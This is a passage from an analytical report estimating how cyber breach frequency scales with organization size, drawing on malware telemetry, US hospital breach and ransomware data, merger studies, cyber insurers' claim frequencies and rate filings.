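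Kotzias and colleagues' own data, which cover 82 million Windows machines at 28,000 companies over nearly three years, show that the share of affected companies reveals little when incidents are common. Between 13% and 41% of machines encountered malicious software, depending on how strictly the researchers defined it, but 91% to 97% of companies did. Every company without an encounter had fewer than 100 machines, and most had only one. Even at the 13% rate, a company with 50 machines would have only about a one in a thousand chance of avoiding malware if encounters were independent (own calculation).

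Kotzias and colleagues also counted each industry's internet addresses on blacklists, which record addresses that have sent spam or taken part in attacks. Only one of the ten industries with the most blacklisted addresses was among the ten with the highest share of infected machines. The mismatch is partly because they compared a total with a share, and industries with more addresses tend to have more of them blacklisted. But they also found that blacklists miss much of the malware inside companies, so an exponent based on signs of infection visible from outside may not hold for the infections themselves.

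Infections are also far from independent within a company. In the same data, 103,000 machines encountered ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. That is only 0.13% of the machines (own calculation), but they belonged to 31% of the companies. How they clustered depended on how the ransomware spread:

| Ransomware | Machines | Companies | Machines per affected company (own calculation) |
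|---|---|---|---|
| TeslaCrypt | 9,400 | 2,900 | 3 |
| Locky | 20,300 | 5,200 | 4 |
| WannaCry | 30,100 | 872 | 35 |
| Petya | 11,200 | 155 | 72 |

WannaCry affected more machines than any other ransomware but ranked only seventh by number of companies. It spread by itself between machines through a Windows flaw that already had a patch. That one unpatched flaw caused dozens of infections in a company, which would count as a single breach. If large networks have more and larger outbreaks than small ones, the number of infected machines can grow in proportion to size while the number of incidents grows more slowly. That would help reconcile the β of about 1 for infected machines with the limit of 0.67 for public breaches.

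## Number of sites and subsidiaries and breach frequency

Each site where an organization operates, such as a hospital, shop or warehouse, adds entrances, local staff and contractors, and often its own computer systems. But a central security team or login system may protect all the sites at once, and a single ransomware break-in can infect dozens of machines and spread across sites. The number of incidents could therefore grow in proportion to the number of sites or hardly at all.

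There is little evidence on how breach frequency varies with the number of sites or subsidiaries, and no published study appears to estimate a scaling exponent for the number of sites. Most of the relevant data come from American hospitals, because federal law requires them to report breaches of patient records. The Department of Health and Human Services publishes every reported breach that affects 500 or more people.

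### The size of a single hospital

Several studies relate breaches to the number of beds, which measures how large a site is, not how many sites an organization has. *Data Breach Locations, Types, and Associated Characteristics Among US Hospitals* (2018) covers 215 published breaches at 185 acute care hospitals between October 2009 and July 2016. The odds of a breach (the chance of having one divided by the chance of having none) were 0.3 times as high at hospitals with fewer than 100 beds as at those with 400 or more. For hospitals in between, they were 0.6 times as high. When breaches are rare, the odds are close to the rate. If a typical small hospital has 40 beds and a typical large one has 600 (own calculation),

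β = log(1 / 0.3) / log(600 / 40) = 0.44

The published confidence interval is 0.19 to 0.59. The 500-person threshold probably makes the estimate too high, because a laptop stolen from a small hospital is less likely to hold 500 patients' records.

Teaching status mattered more than number of beds. Teaching hospitals had five times the odds of a breach of other hospitals in the same size class, about the same difference as having 37 times as many beds (own calculation). *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* shows the same pattern in another sample. Hospitals with a breach averaged 349 beds and those without averaged 225, but 61% of hospitals with a breach were teaching hospitals, compared with 7% of those without. Turnover among students and researchers may explain part of the gap. Teaching hospitals also tend to be large, so a regression that holds teaching status constant removes some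 of the effect of size.

*Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* (Dolezel, Beauvais and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which smaller, nonacademic hospitals were more likely to have a breach. Its own analysis of 1,032 counties links breaches to heavier inpatient workloads. But the model does not include the number of hospitals in each county, and a county with five hospitals has more chances of a breach than a county with one.

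The exponent of 0.44 mainly describes physical theft and carelessness. Thefts occurred at 112 of the 185 hospitals and hacking at 27. Hacking has since become more common than theft. Of the 6,612 health care breaches published between October 2009 and December 2025, 55% were hacking or other computer incidents and 15% were thefts, according to *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*.

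*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) compared 163 hospitals hit by ransomware between 2016 and 2021 with 4,368 others. The attacked hospitals had average revenue of $361 million, against $222 million for the rest. If the logarithm of hospital revenue follows a bell curve, β is ln(361 / 222) divided by the variance of that logarithm. Assuming a variance of 1, β is 0.49; it is 0.69 if the variance is 0.7 and 0.30 if it is 1.6 (own calculation).

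### Hospitals that belong to a system

About two-thirds of American hospitals belong to a system, a group under common ownership. McGlave and colleagues found that 69.9% of attacked hospitals belonged to one, compared with 67.5% of other hospitals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The odds of an attack were about 1.12 times as high for hospitals in a system as for independent ones (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.57, own calculation). System membership did not predict breaches in the 2018 study either.

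Incidents can grow more slowly than the number of hospitals even if the risk per hospital stays the same, because one attack can reach several hospitals. Suppose a system has k hospitals, each with the same chance p of being hit as an independent hospital, and the average attack reaches m of them. The system then has k × p / m attacks. β is 1 if every attack stops at one hospital, and 0 if every attack reaches all k, since the system then has no more attacks than a single hospital.

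Many attacks reach several sites. In May 2024, ransomware that had infected one employee's computer disrupted clinical operations for nearly a month at Ascension, a system with 140 hospitals. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) covers 374 attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021, 53% of which affected more than one facility. Attacks confined to one facility fell from 25 in 2016 to 21 in 2021, while those affecting several rose from 18 to 70. Neprash and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards larger organizations. But an attack on a large system that reaches only one clinic counts as a single-facility attack, so the change could also mean that attackers became better at spreading between sites.

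Combining these studies gives a rough exponent for how breach frequency scales with the number of hospitals. Both ransomware studies use the same database and cover the same six years. Neprash and colleagues count 82 attacks that affected hospitals, and McGlave and colleagues count 163 hospitals that were hit, so the average attack reached about two hospitals. The number of systems comes from *Data Breaches in Multihospital Systems* (Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im, 2020), which covers 446 systems from 2009 to 2017, or about 425 in an average year. The table assumes that each attack on an independent hospital reached only that hospital and assigns the remaining attacks to systems (own calculation).

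| | Independent hospitals | Hospital systems |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1,469 | 3,062 |
| Organizations | 1,469 | 425 |
| Hospitals hit | 49 | 114 |
| Attacks | 49 | 33 |
| Attacks per organization in six years | 0.033 | 0.078 |

The average system has 7.2 hospitals and 2.3 times as many attacks as an independent hospital, which gives

β = log 2.3 / log 7.2 = 0.43

Chance alone could shift the estimate of β, 0.43, by about 0.2 in either direction. The estimate also depends on how well the datasets match. If ten of the 82 attacks affected only specialty hospitals, which McGlave and colleagues excluded, β would be 0.25. Proportional growth would require about 102 attacks on systems instead of 33, which is more than the database has for all hospitals. The database relies on public sources, so it may miss more attacks on independent hospitals than on large systems, which would make 0.43 too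 high.

### Different systems under one owner

Hospital systems with the same number of sites can differ in how those sites work together. Tanriverdi and colleagues used 3,823 yearly observations to test whether variety among a system's hospitals increases breaches. They found more breaches where member hospitals had more complex software, outside partnerships or mixes of care. Standardizing security across the hospitals offset some of the increase.

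A later version of the study covers 445 systems. Texas McCombs' *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure*, a summary from the lead researcher's business school, reports that systems with the greatest variety of patient referrals between hospitals were 29% more likely than average to have a breach. Breaches were also more common where member hospitals made their own strategic decisions. The study estimates that a shared platform for patient data, with common formats and security settings, would reduce breaches by up to 47% in the most complicated systems.

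These figures suggest that the exponent for the number of hospitals depends on how an organization adds sites. Ten hospitals with identical software and central management should have fewer breaches than ten that each kept their own software and management. The figures cannot be converted into an exponent, because they measure how varied a system is. The 47% is also a prediction from differences between systems, and the systems that built such platforms may have been better run in other ways.

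### Breaches around hospital mergers

Mergers show what happens when an organization adds sites that already have their own systems. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, matched 880 hospital deals with federal breach reports from 2010 to 2022. Hospitals that merge may differ from those that never do, so Clement compared each deal with others that closed at least two years later. Each comparison covered the same dates for both, from one year before the earlier deal closed to one year after.

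About 6% of the merging group reported a breach in that window, compared with 3% of the group that had yet to merge. After adjustment for hospital size, profitability and other factors, the increase was 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 7.3 (own calculation). When Clement analyzed the parties separately, the increase was 3.3 points for buyers. The increases for the hospitals being bought (1.3 points) and for sellers (0.4 points) were smaller and not statistically significant.

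Hacking accounts for most of the increase. Its probability rose from 0.5% to 2.6%, while that of breaches caused by staff, such as lost records and improper access, rose from 2.7% to 3.5%, a difference that could be chance. About 60% of the rise in hacking came before the deals closed, when the networks were still separate (own calculation), so connecting two incompatible networks cannot explain that part. Clement argues that criminals learn from news of a merger that the hospitals have money for a ransom. Lawyers preparing a deal might also push hospitals to report attacks they would otherwise have kept quiet. Clement considers this unlikely to explain the whole increase, because more than a third of it was ransomware, which is hard to hide.

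The study measures a temporary rise in risk, not the lasting effect of owning more hospitals. But if large hospital systems were always merging and small ones never were, a doubling of risk would add 0.30 to β in a comparison between systems that differ tenfold in size (own calculation). Growth through newly built sites would avoid that extra risk. Acquired hospitals can also keep separate computer systems for a long time. Clement cites research in which only a third of acquired hospitals had installed the buyer's type of medical records system within three years.

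### Burglary and theft at business premises

Physical crime should depend more directly on the number of sites, since a burglar who breaks into one shop has not entered the chain's other shops. The main official source on crime against businesses in England and Wales is the Commercial Victimisation Survey (CVS), run by the Home Office, the British interior ministry. According to the *CVS 2012 Technical Report*, the 1994 and 2002 surveys measured crime at individual premises rather than across whole firms, although the 2002 round added a small postal survey of head offices.

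The published rates are per site. The Home Office's *Crime Against Businesses* (2014) reports 30,466 incidents per 1,000 wholesale and retail premises in London, or about 30 at each. Multiplying this by 100 to estimate incidents at a chain with 100 London shops assumes that incidents grow in proportion to the number of sites (β = 1). This assumption would be wrong if chains protect their shops better than independent owners do, or choose busier streets. Testing it requires comparing chain branches with independent shops of similar size in the same trade and area.

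The share of victims is even less useful for this purpose. The Home Office (2004) reports that 74% of retailers in the 2002 survey had experienced at least one crime in the previous year. If each shop independently had a 74% chance of experiencing a crime, 93% of firms with two shops and over 99% of firms with four would be victims (own calculation), so the share could hardly rise further with the number of sites.

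### A model of firms as groups of subunits

In *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion*, Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui treat a firm as a set of subunits, such as subsidiaries or departments. As in models of disease, each subunit is susceptible, infected or removed (recovered or secured). Infection can come from outside the firm or from another of its subunits.

The model assumes that every subunit faces the same risk from outside. If that risk adds up to Λ over an outbreak, a firm with K subunits has an incident rate of K × Λ, so β is 1 by construction. After the first infection, each uninfected sister subunit has a probability a of catching it from inside the firm. Internal spread makes an incident larger but does not change how often a firm has one.

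The simulated results reflect the assumption. Over 100 days, 79.4% of firms with one subunit avoid infection, compared with 6.0% of firms with twelve. Converted to rates, these figures give an infection rate 12.2 times as high for firms with twelve subunits as for firms with one, and a β of 1.01 (own calculation). The paper's table gives the probabilities of *no* infection, so larger firms are more likely to be infected, not less likely as the paper's text states.

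Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui fitted the model to daily counts of victims of LockBit, a ransomware group, from May to July 2024. They estimated a at 0.586, which would mean that an infected firm with twelve subunits has about seven of them infected on average (own calculation). The LockBit data did not record the victims' sizes or which subunits were infected. The researchers inferred the sizes from 2,929 firms in the Paris region, and estimated each firm's number of subunits by dividing its revenue by the sample average and rounding up. The value of a is therefore the one that best reproduces the outbreak's course under these assumptions, rather than a measurement of spread inside firms.

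The overall level of risk is also implausibly high for ordinary firms. In the model, a single ransomware group infects 21% of the smallest firms within 100 days, whereas only 1% of British businesses reported any ransomware in a year.

The hospital figures allow a rough check of the model. With 7.2 hospitals in a system and an a of 0.586, the average attack would reach 4.6 hospitals. If attacks are rare, each hospital in a system would then be 4.6 times as likely to be hit as an independent one, but the actual ratio is about 1.1. The model's estimate of spread is fairly close, since the table above implies 3.5 hospitals per attack on a system, or an a of 0.4. The larger error is the assumption that hospitals in systems face the same outside risk as independent ones. Attacks on systems started only about a third as often per hospital as attacks on independent hospitals (own calculation).

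### Data that would give an exponent for sites

Estimating β directly requires a list of organizations that includes those without incidents, the number of sites each one had in each year, and a count of incidents that includes an attack on several sites only once. A Poisson or negative binomial regression of the incident count on the logarithm of the number of sites could then estimate β.

Adding total beds or employees as a second predictor would separate the effect of having more sites from the effect of being larger. Recording how many sites each incident reached would show how far attacks spread.

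Tanriverdi and colleagues' data on hospital systems already have most of this structure. If the natural logarithm of the number of sites has a standard deviation of 1, a Poisson regression with 100 incidents estimates β with a standard error of about 0.1 (own calculation). Even if over-dispersion doubled that error, a sample of that size could distinguish an exponent of 0.4 from proportional growth (an exponent of 1).

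## What insurers' claims and prices show

Insurers know how many policies they sold to firms of each size, so they can calculate claim frequency, the number of claims per policy per year. The two-group formula for β applies directly to this rate. Claims also include some breaches that never become public.

### Claim frequency by revenue

Three insurers published figures by revenue for 2025. Coalition, a cyber insurer, has more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries (Coalition, 2026). It received 5.72 claims per 100 policies from businesses with more than $100 million in revenue and 1.21 from those with less than $25 million, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives claims per 100 policies for three regions.

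At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) gives claim frequency only as an index, with the 2021 figure for all At-Bay customers set to 100. The bands appear to use the same base, since the top band stood at 280 in 2022, when the index for all customers was 96. If so, the ratio of two bands' index values equals the ratio of their claim frequencies.

| Insurer and market | Small firms | Medium firms | Large firms | β, small to large |
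|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, five countries | 1.21 (under $25 million) | – | 5.72 (over $100 million) | 0.41 |
| At-Bay (index) | 94 (under $25 million) | 294 | 631 ($100 million to $500 million) | 0.50 |
| Chubb, United States | 1.39 (under $100 million) | 5.22 | 9.95 ($1 billion or more) | 0.35 |
| Chubb, Europe and UK | 1.58 (up to $10 million) | 1.51 | 1.75 ($500 million or more) | 0.02 |
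| Chubb, Australia and New Zealand | 0.29 (up to $10 million) | 1.34 | 14.22 ($500 million or more) | 0.63 |

The last column is this report's own calculation, based on assumed revenues for typical firms. These are $5 million and $220 million for Coalition and At-Bay, $10 million and $3 billion for Chubb in the United States, and $3 million and $1.5 billion for Chubb elsewhere. For Coalition, the assumed revenues differ by a factor of 44. If the true factor were 20, β would be 0.52, and if it were 100, β would be 0.34. At-Bay's figures are the least sensitive to these assumptions, because its two upper bands have limits at both ends. Between those two bands, β is 0.52 if a typical medium firm has revenue of $50 million.

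Chubb's exponent for the United States was between 0.35 and 0.44 in every year from 2022 to 2025. The year-to-year changes come mainly from large companies, whose claims fell from about 15 per 100 policies in 2024 to 10 in 2025, a drop Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) also reports. In Europe, the exponent was 0.16 from 2022 to 2024. It fell almost to zero in 2025 because claims from small firms nearly doubled, while those from medium and large firms fell to a five-year low, according to Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026).

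### Lawsuits and break-ins

Chubb attributes the gap between American and European claims mainly to lawsuits. Small firms claim about equally often in both regions, but larger American firms also claim for privacy lawsuits, many of which don't involve a breach. In one of Chubb's examples, a company settled for $6.5 million after law firms made thousands of demands over tracking software on its website. If lawyers prefer to sue large companies, the American exponent partly reflects that preference.

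At-Bay's figures allow a partial check, because they separate ransomware from other claims. Between small and large firms, the exponent for all claims rose from 0.38 in 2022 to 0.50 in 2025, while the exponent for ransomware fell from 0.49 to 0.40 (own calculation). Liability claims quadrupled over the same period and could have caused the rise in the overall exponent, but At-Bay doesn't break them down by revenue. The fall for ransomware fits At-Bay's account of Akira, a criminal group behind more than 40% of the insurer's ransomware claims in 2025. Akira looked for companies with a particular brand of remote-access device and attacked them regardless of size.

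Lawsuits can't explain the Australian figures, however. Chubb describes the legal environment there as relatively benign, yet large firms claimed 49 times as often as small ones. Chubb doesn't explain the difference or state how many policies it sold in each band. Australia has few large companies, so the frequency for that band may be based on a small number of claims, but it was above 7 per 100 policies in each of the last four years. Chubb's figures give exponents from 0.02 to 0.63 in a single year, a wider range than any error in the assumed revenues could produce.

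### Claims compared with public records

In the United States, claim frequency is five to seven times as high for large firms as for small ones, and lawsuits cannot explain the fourfold difference in ransomware claims. The Cyentia Institute concedes that reporting bias could explain the whole effect of size. If it did, and firms of all sizes claimed for their breaches equally often, claim frequency would be about the same in every revenue band. Only the European figures for 2025 come close to that pattern.

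Claims suggest that public records exaggerate the effect of size. Chubb's American revenue bands and the Cyentia Institute's revenue tiers both have boundaries at $100 million and $1 billion. In 2024, firms in the tier just above $1 billion had 4.4 times as many publicly recorded incidents per firm as those in the $100 million to $1 billion tier. Chubb's claim frequency was 2.5 times as high in the upper band as in the lower one in 2024, and 1.9 times as high in 2025. If claims follow the true rate, a tenfold increase in revenue makes an incident 1.8 to 2.3 times as likely to become public. This puts γ, the exponent for reporting bias, between 0.25 and 0.37 (own calculation).

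Below $100 million in revenue, the comparison depends on how small Chubb's customers are. Publicly recorded incidents per firm are 3.4 times as high in the $100 million to $1 billion tier as in the tier below it, and 13.6 times as high as among firms with less than $10 million. In 2024, Chubb's claims were five times as high in its medium band as in its small band. Reporting bias at this end of the scale could therefore be large if most of Chubb's small customers have revenue under $10 million, or absent if most have more (own calculation).

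### What claims leave out

A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. Firms have little reason to file claims for incidents that cost less than their deductible, and large firms usually accept higher deductibles in return for lower premiums. Email account takeovers made up 31% of Coalition's claims in 2025, with an average loss of $27,000. A company with a $100,000 deductible would recover nothing for a loss of that size.

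If the share of incidents that exceed the deductible falls with size as N^(−δ), claim frequency grows as N^(β − δ). Suppose 80% of incidents exceed the deductible at a firm with $5 million in revenue, but only 40% at one with $220 million. Then δ is log 2 / log 44, or 0.18, and Coalition's 0.41 would correspond to a true exponent of 0.59 (own calculation). The actual effect could be smaller, because the same type of incident usually costs a large firm more. Deductibles may also explain part of the difference between claims and public records, in which case the estimates of γ above are too high.

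Insurers don't all count claims the same way. At-Bay received more than 6,500 claims over 100,000 policy years, according to FF News' *1 in 3 Ransomware Claims Started with SonicWall in 2025* (2026). That is about 6.5 claims per 100 policies a year, about four times Coalition's overall rate of 1.54 for 2025. A broader definition of a claim changes β only if its effect varies with firm size.

Firms that buy insurance may also differ from those that don't. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that about a third of American companies had some cyber cover, ranging from barely 5% of manufacturers to nearly half of companies in health care, technology and retail. The share of corporate insurance clients that chose cyber cover rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020, according to a government report cited by the Atlantic Council. More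 recently, rising costs and narrower cover have led some policyholders to insure themselves or go without, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank.

This selection can bias β in either direction. If small firms buy insurance mainly when they feel exposed, β may be too low. It would be 0.18 too low over a 44-fold range of revenue if insured small firms had twice the incident rate of small firms in general and insured large firms were typical of large firms (own calculation). If insurers instead turn away small applicants with poor security, insured small firms will have fewer incidents than other small firms, and β will be too high.

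Large firms also stack policies from several insurers, because a single insurer seldom offers more than $25 million of cover. In this arrangement, called a tower, each policy pays only once a loss has exhausted those below it. Romanosky and colleagues cite towers of $200 million to $300 million. The upper policies rarely receive a claim, even if the company has frequent incidents. If a third of an insurer's policies for large companies were upper policies and none had a claim, its claim frequency for large companies would be a third too low. Over Chubb's American range of revenue, that would reduce β by 0.07 (own calculation).

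### Claim counts without policy counts

Many reports on insurance claims don't include claim frequency. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, collected from several insurers. Firms with less than $2 billion in revenue made 98% of them. The study doesn't give the number of policies held by smaller or larger firms, so this share doesn't show whether smaller firms are more frequent victims.

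The same split is compatible with almost any exponent. Average revenue was $108 million in the smaller group and $12.5 billion in the larger one, a ratio of 116. The table shows what β would be for different numbers of policies (own calculation).

| Policies sold to smaller firms for each one sold to a large company | Claim frequency of large companies relative to smaller firms | β |
|---|---|---|
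| 5 | 0.1 | −0.48 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 204 | 1.12 |

The 98% figure is also uncertain, because NetDiligence doesn't know the revenue of the companies behind 32% of the claims. The published shares add up to 98% only if all of those companies are counted in the smaller group. If 5% of the claims with unknown revenue came from large companies, the number of large-company claims would nearly double.

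NetDiligence's data are more informative about severity than about frequency, because severity can be measured without knowing how many firms were insured. Costs reached $5 million or more in 24% of claims from large companies and 0.7% of claims from smaller firms. The average incident cost $11.9 million at large companies and $325,000 at smaller firms. These averages imply that cost per incident grew as revenue to the power 0.76 (own calculation).

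### Revenue and address counts as predictors

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, arranges insurance for insurers and can collect claims data from many of them. Its 2024 study, *Scanning the Horizon*, compares claims with data from Bitsight, which scans the internet and rates companies' security from outside. The study covers more than 62,000 companies in 67 countries, with a total of 589 million internet addresses and over 1,000 claims above a minimum size.

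Gallagher Re used gradient boosting, a machine learning method that adds up many small models, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. When the model used only security data, the fifth of companies it rated worst were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the fifth it rated best. Adding revenue, industry, country and the amount of cover raised this ratio to 6.93. The security data was mainly useful for identifying the worst companies, since those with excellent outward-facing security did not make materially fewer claims than those with good security.

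Revenue was the strongest single predictor of claims, followed by the number of internet addresses, which predicted claims better than any measure of security. Gallagher Re found little correlation between revenue and the number of addresses. Some companies with high revenue have few addresses, and insurers that price by revenue alone may overcharge them. The weak correlation also means that an exponent for revenue can't be used as an exponent for the number of machines.

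Address counts are an imperfect measure of machines. Companies receive addresses in blocks, and Gallagher Re found that address counts clustered at the standard block sizes. The companies in the study averaged about 9,500 addresses each and together held 14% of all possible IPv4 addresses (own calculation). Many of these addresses are probably unused or serve telecommunications companies' customers, so the count may exaggerate exposure, as it did for hosting providers.

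A predictor's importance depends on how much it varies as well as on how strongly it affects claims, so a ranking of predictors does not give their exponents. Suppose claim frequency grows as the 0.4 power of revenue and in direct proportion to the number of addresses. If revenue varies a thousandfold among policyholders and addresses tenfold, revenue accounts for a 16-fold difference in claim frequency and addresses for a tenfold one. Revenue would rank first, although its exponent is less than half that of addresses (own calculation).

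Gradient boosting also usually uses decision trees, which split companies at thresholds, such as revenue above or below $50 million. Replacing revenue with its square would keep the companies in the same order, so the trees could split them the same way. Revenue would then be just as important, but its exponent would be half as large. Gallagher Re also warns that the model can divide importance among correlated predictors.

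The study doesn't report claim frequency by number of addresses, so it provides no β for addresses. RiskRecon's figures on public breaches therefore remain the best evidence on how breach frequency varies with the number of machines a company has.

### From claim frequency to premium

Insurers also reveal what they believe about size through their prices. In most American states, an insurer that sells standard policies must file its rates with a regulator, and the filings are public. The basic calculation is

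premium = (claim frequency × average payment per claim) / (1 − load)

where the load is the share of the premium set aside for expenses and profit. The slides for a talk by Romanosky and colleagues, also titled *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, give an example for small businesses. The insurer expected computer attacks to cause 0.20 claims per 100 policies a year, at $49,800 each. That comes to $99.60 per policy, and a load of 35% raises the premium to $153.

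In this example, every customer pays the same price, which amounts to assuming that size has no effect. For the 2019 paper, Romanosky and colleagues examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California. They found 69 different rate schedules, the tables and formulas insurers use to calculate premiums. Nineteen set a flat rate, and the other 50 started from a base rate and adjusted it for factors such as industry, claims history and the amount of cover. The base rate typically depends on the customer's assets or revenue.

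One schedule in the slides sets the base rate by total assets, from $5,000 for companies with up to $100 million to $45,000 for those with $75 billion to $100 billion. The base rate buys up to $1 million of cover. If a customer wants a higher limit (the most the policy will pay), the insurer multiplies the base rate by a limit factor. The table applies the schedule to two invented companies, before any adjustment for industry or security (own calculation).

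| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $200 million | $80 billion |
| Base rate | $7,000 | $45,000 |
| Limit chosen | $1 million | $10 million |
| Limit factor | 1 | 4.786 |
| Premium | $7,000 | $215,370 |

The larger company has 400 times the assets and pays 31 times the premium, which gives an exponent of 0.57. Nearly half of that exponent comes from the larger company's higher coverage limit. The base rates alone differ by a factor of 6.4, for an exponent of 0.31.

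Larger companies tend to have costlier incidents, so insurers would expect to pay them more even if they claimed no more often. This makes the exponent for frequency lower than 0.31. Fixed costs have the opposite effect, since selling a policy to a small company costs nearly as much as selling one to a large company. If $1,500 of each base rate covers such costs, the exponent for the remainder is 0.35 (own calculation).

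The limit factors reflect the insurer's view of severity. Up to a limit of $25 million, each factor equals the limit in millions of dollars raised to the power 0.68. If the factors match expected payments, the chance that a loss exceeds a given amount falls by only about half each time that amount rises tenfold (own calculation). However, one insurer in the filings took its limit factors from its professional liability insurance, so such factors may not reflect any cyber loss data.

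In actual claims, severity also rises with customer size. Coalition's average loss was $268,000 for its largest customers and $77,000 for its smallest, which implies a severity exponent of 0.33. The exponent is 0.15 for At-Bay and 0.60 for Chubb in the United States. Adding these to the frequency exponents gives exponents for the cost of claims per policy of 0.74 for Coalition, 0.65 for At-Bay and 0.95 for Chubb (own calculation). Estimating β from a premium that fully reflected these costs would therefore give a value roughly one and a third to nearly three times the correct one.

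### How insurers choose their rates

Filed rates are weak evidence of how size affects risk, because many insurers had little data when setting them. Romanosky and colleagues found explanations of the rates in 56 filings. Some insurers cited surveys or their own staff's judgment, and several had studied competitors' prices. One used trends from insurance for people who manage pension funds, and another reported receiving no claims in three years. If insurers copy one another, agreement between their rates doesn't show that the rates are right.

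Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, collected rate schedules from 26 insurers in California. In one schedule, the base rate is $2,603 for firms with $10 million to $20 million in revenue and $5,225 for those with $50 million to $100 million, so the rate scales with revenue to the power of 0.43 (own calculation). Woods and colleagues found that some insurers charge large companies 100 times as much as small ones, and interpret this as a sign that expected losses are up to 100 times as large. They also warn that insurers may deliberately charge too little to gain data on a new kind of risk or to balance their exposure to natural disasters.

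Prices contain even less information about how risk grows with the number of machines. *Exposure Measures for Pricing and Analyzing the Risks in Cyber Insurance* (Bean, 2020) recommends that insurers price cover for damage to computer systems by the number of devices or user accounts. Bean chose these measures by reasoning about how losses arise, because there was too little loss data to test them. Romanosky and colleagues found that only a few insurers' application forms at the time included a question about how many devices, addresses or websites the customer had.

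## Why breach rates usually grow more slowly than size

Most of the exponents for breaches of organizations lie between 0.2 and 0.7. Reporting bias is unlikely to explain why they are below 1, because on balance it makes them too high. Breach rates would grow in proportion to size if every machine had the same risk, independent of the others, and if records counted every break-in separately. Four explanations each drop one of these conditions and lead to different predictions.

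| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Larger organizations defend their machines better | Among organizations with equally good security, growth is proportional |
| Attackers choose organizations by expected profit | The exponent is higher for attacks that take effort than for cheap, automated ones |
| Machines share failures | The exponent rises with size |
| Records count one intrusion into many machines as one incident | The exponent falls with size |

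### Better defence at larger firms

Baksy and Caratelli (2026), in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, measured each firm's defence by the share of its staff with a cybersecurity job, which they estimated from LinkedIn data covering nearly 90 million American workers a year. The share rises steeply with firm size and was 0.46% at large firms in 2024. It also rises as an individual firm grows, about 30% more steeply than in a simple comparison across firms (own calculation). At 0.46%, a firm with 20,000 employees has 92 security specialists, while a firm with 100 employees would have less than half of one.

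Large and small firms probably differ less in their defences than in their security staffing. According to their slides for a March 2026 seminar, Baksy and Caratelli identified security workers by job titles such as "security engineer". This method misses general IT workers who also handle security, and outside companies that small firms may pay to do it.

Baksy and Caratelli also built an economic model in which attackers weigh the larger gain from attacking a bigger firm against its stronger defences. In the model, attacks peak among mid-sized firms because the smallest aren't worth the fixed cost of an attack and the largest are hard to break into. The security level grows as the number of security workers to the power 0.175, so a firm with 100 times as many workers has 2.2 times the security level (own calculation). Because the formula uses the total number of security workers rather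 than the number per machine, it makes two assumptions that favour large firms: that a team protects a large network as well as it would a small one, and that a large network gives attackers no extra places to try.

The evidence for the peak is thin. Baksy and Caratelli's main data source, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list, doesn't give firm size, and they found too few matches in a database of listed companies, so they used the number of records exposed as a stand-in. Breaches of 1,000 to 10,000 records, which they associate with mid-sized firms, grew from 6.3% of the total to nearly 34%. But the median breach grew from 168 records in 2008 to nearly 2,300 in 2023, so the typical breach moved into that class whether or not the victims' sizes changed. Records are also a poor guide to size, since Maillart and Sornette found that large organizations lose small numbers of records about as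 readily as small ones do.

A second source, the telecommunications company Verizon's incident database, does include size classes. Medium firms (roughly 100 to 1,000 employees) accounted for about 16% of incidents in 2010 and nearly 36% in 2022. If the mix of firm sizes in the economy stayed the same, their incident rate tripled relative to that of all other firms (own calculation). This doesn't show that their rate is higher than that of large firms. If medium firms outnumber large ones ten to one, for example, medium firms have the higher rate only if large firms account for less than 3.6% of incidents.

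The model better matches data from Coveware, a company that helps ransomware victims respond. In that data, the estimated probability of an attack peaks among mid-sized firms, as it does in the model, although Baksy and Caratelli had not fitted the model to that pattern. However, the largest firms may have their own response teams and need Coveware less often, which would also produce a peak. Most sources that give a rate per firm show no such peak. Among Chubb's American customers, those with at least $1 billion in revenue file claims about twice as often as medium-sized ones, and publicly recorded incidents per firm rise up to the highest revenue tier. The national surveys can't show whether the rate falls among the largest firms, because they put every firm with 250 or more employees in one class.

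The US Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* seems to support the model with different data, but it is not an independent test because Baksy, Caratelli and Olson (2025) also wrote it. It uses scores from CyberCube, which rates firms' exposure to attack and their security. Exposure rises with revenue in every sector. Very small firms have fairly good security scores, firms with revenue of $1 million to $10 million have the worst, and scores rise sharply among the largest firms.

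These scores come from a model, not from incidents. The lowest scores go to firms with $1 million to $10 million in revenue, smaller firms than the staffing model would predict. At an assumed $200,000 in revenue per employee, they have 5 to 50 employees, far fewer than the medium firms in Verizon's data. Very small firms may score well without having good defences, because the score combines preparedness with susceptibility to attack. Baksy and colleagues suggest that small firms look well defended mostly because they hold little data worth a ransom. They also report that core technology, such as systems for recovery and for monitoring security events, does "not scale with firm size", which suggests that not every part of defence improves as firms grow.

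Better defence alone could lower β from 1 to 0.5 only if it cut the breach rate per machine tenfold for each hundredfold increase in size. Cyentia's scans found security flaws in larger firms at half the rate found in smaller ones. If the larger firms were a hundred times the size of the smaller ones and breaches were proportional to flaws, that difference would lower β only to 0.85 (own calculation). Among hosting providers, holding measured security constant raised the exponent for phishing but slightly lowered the one for malware. Better defence therefore probably explains part of why β is below 1, but not most of it.

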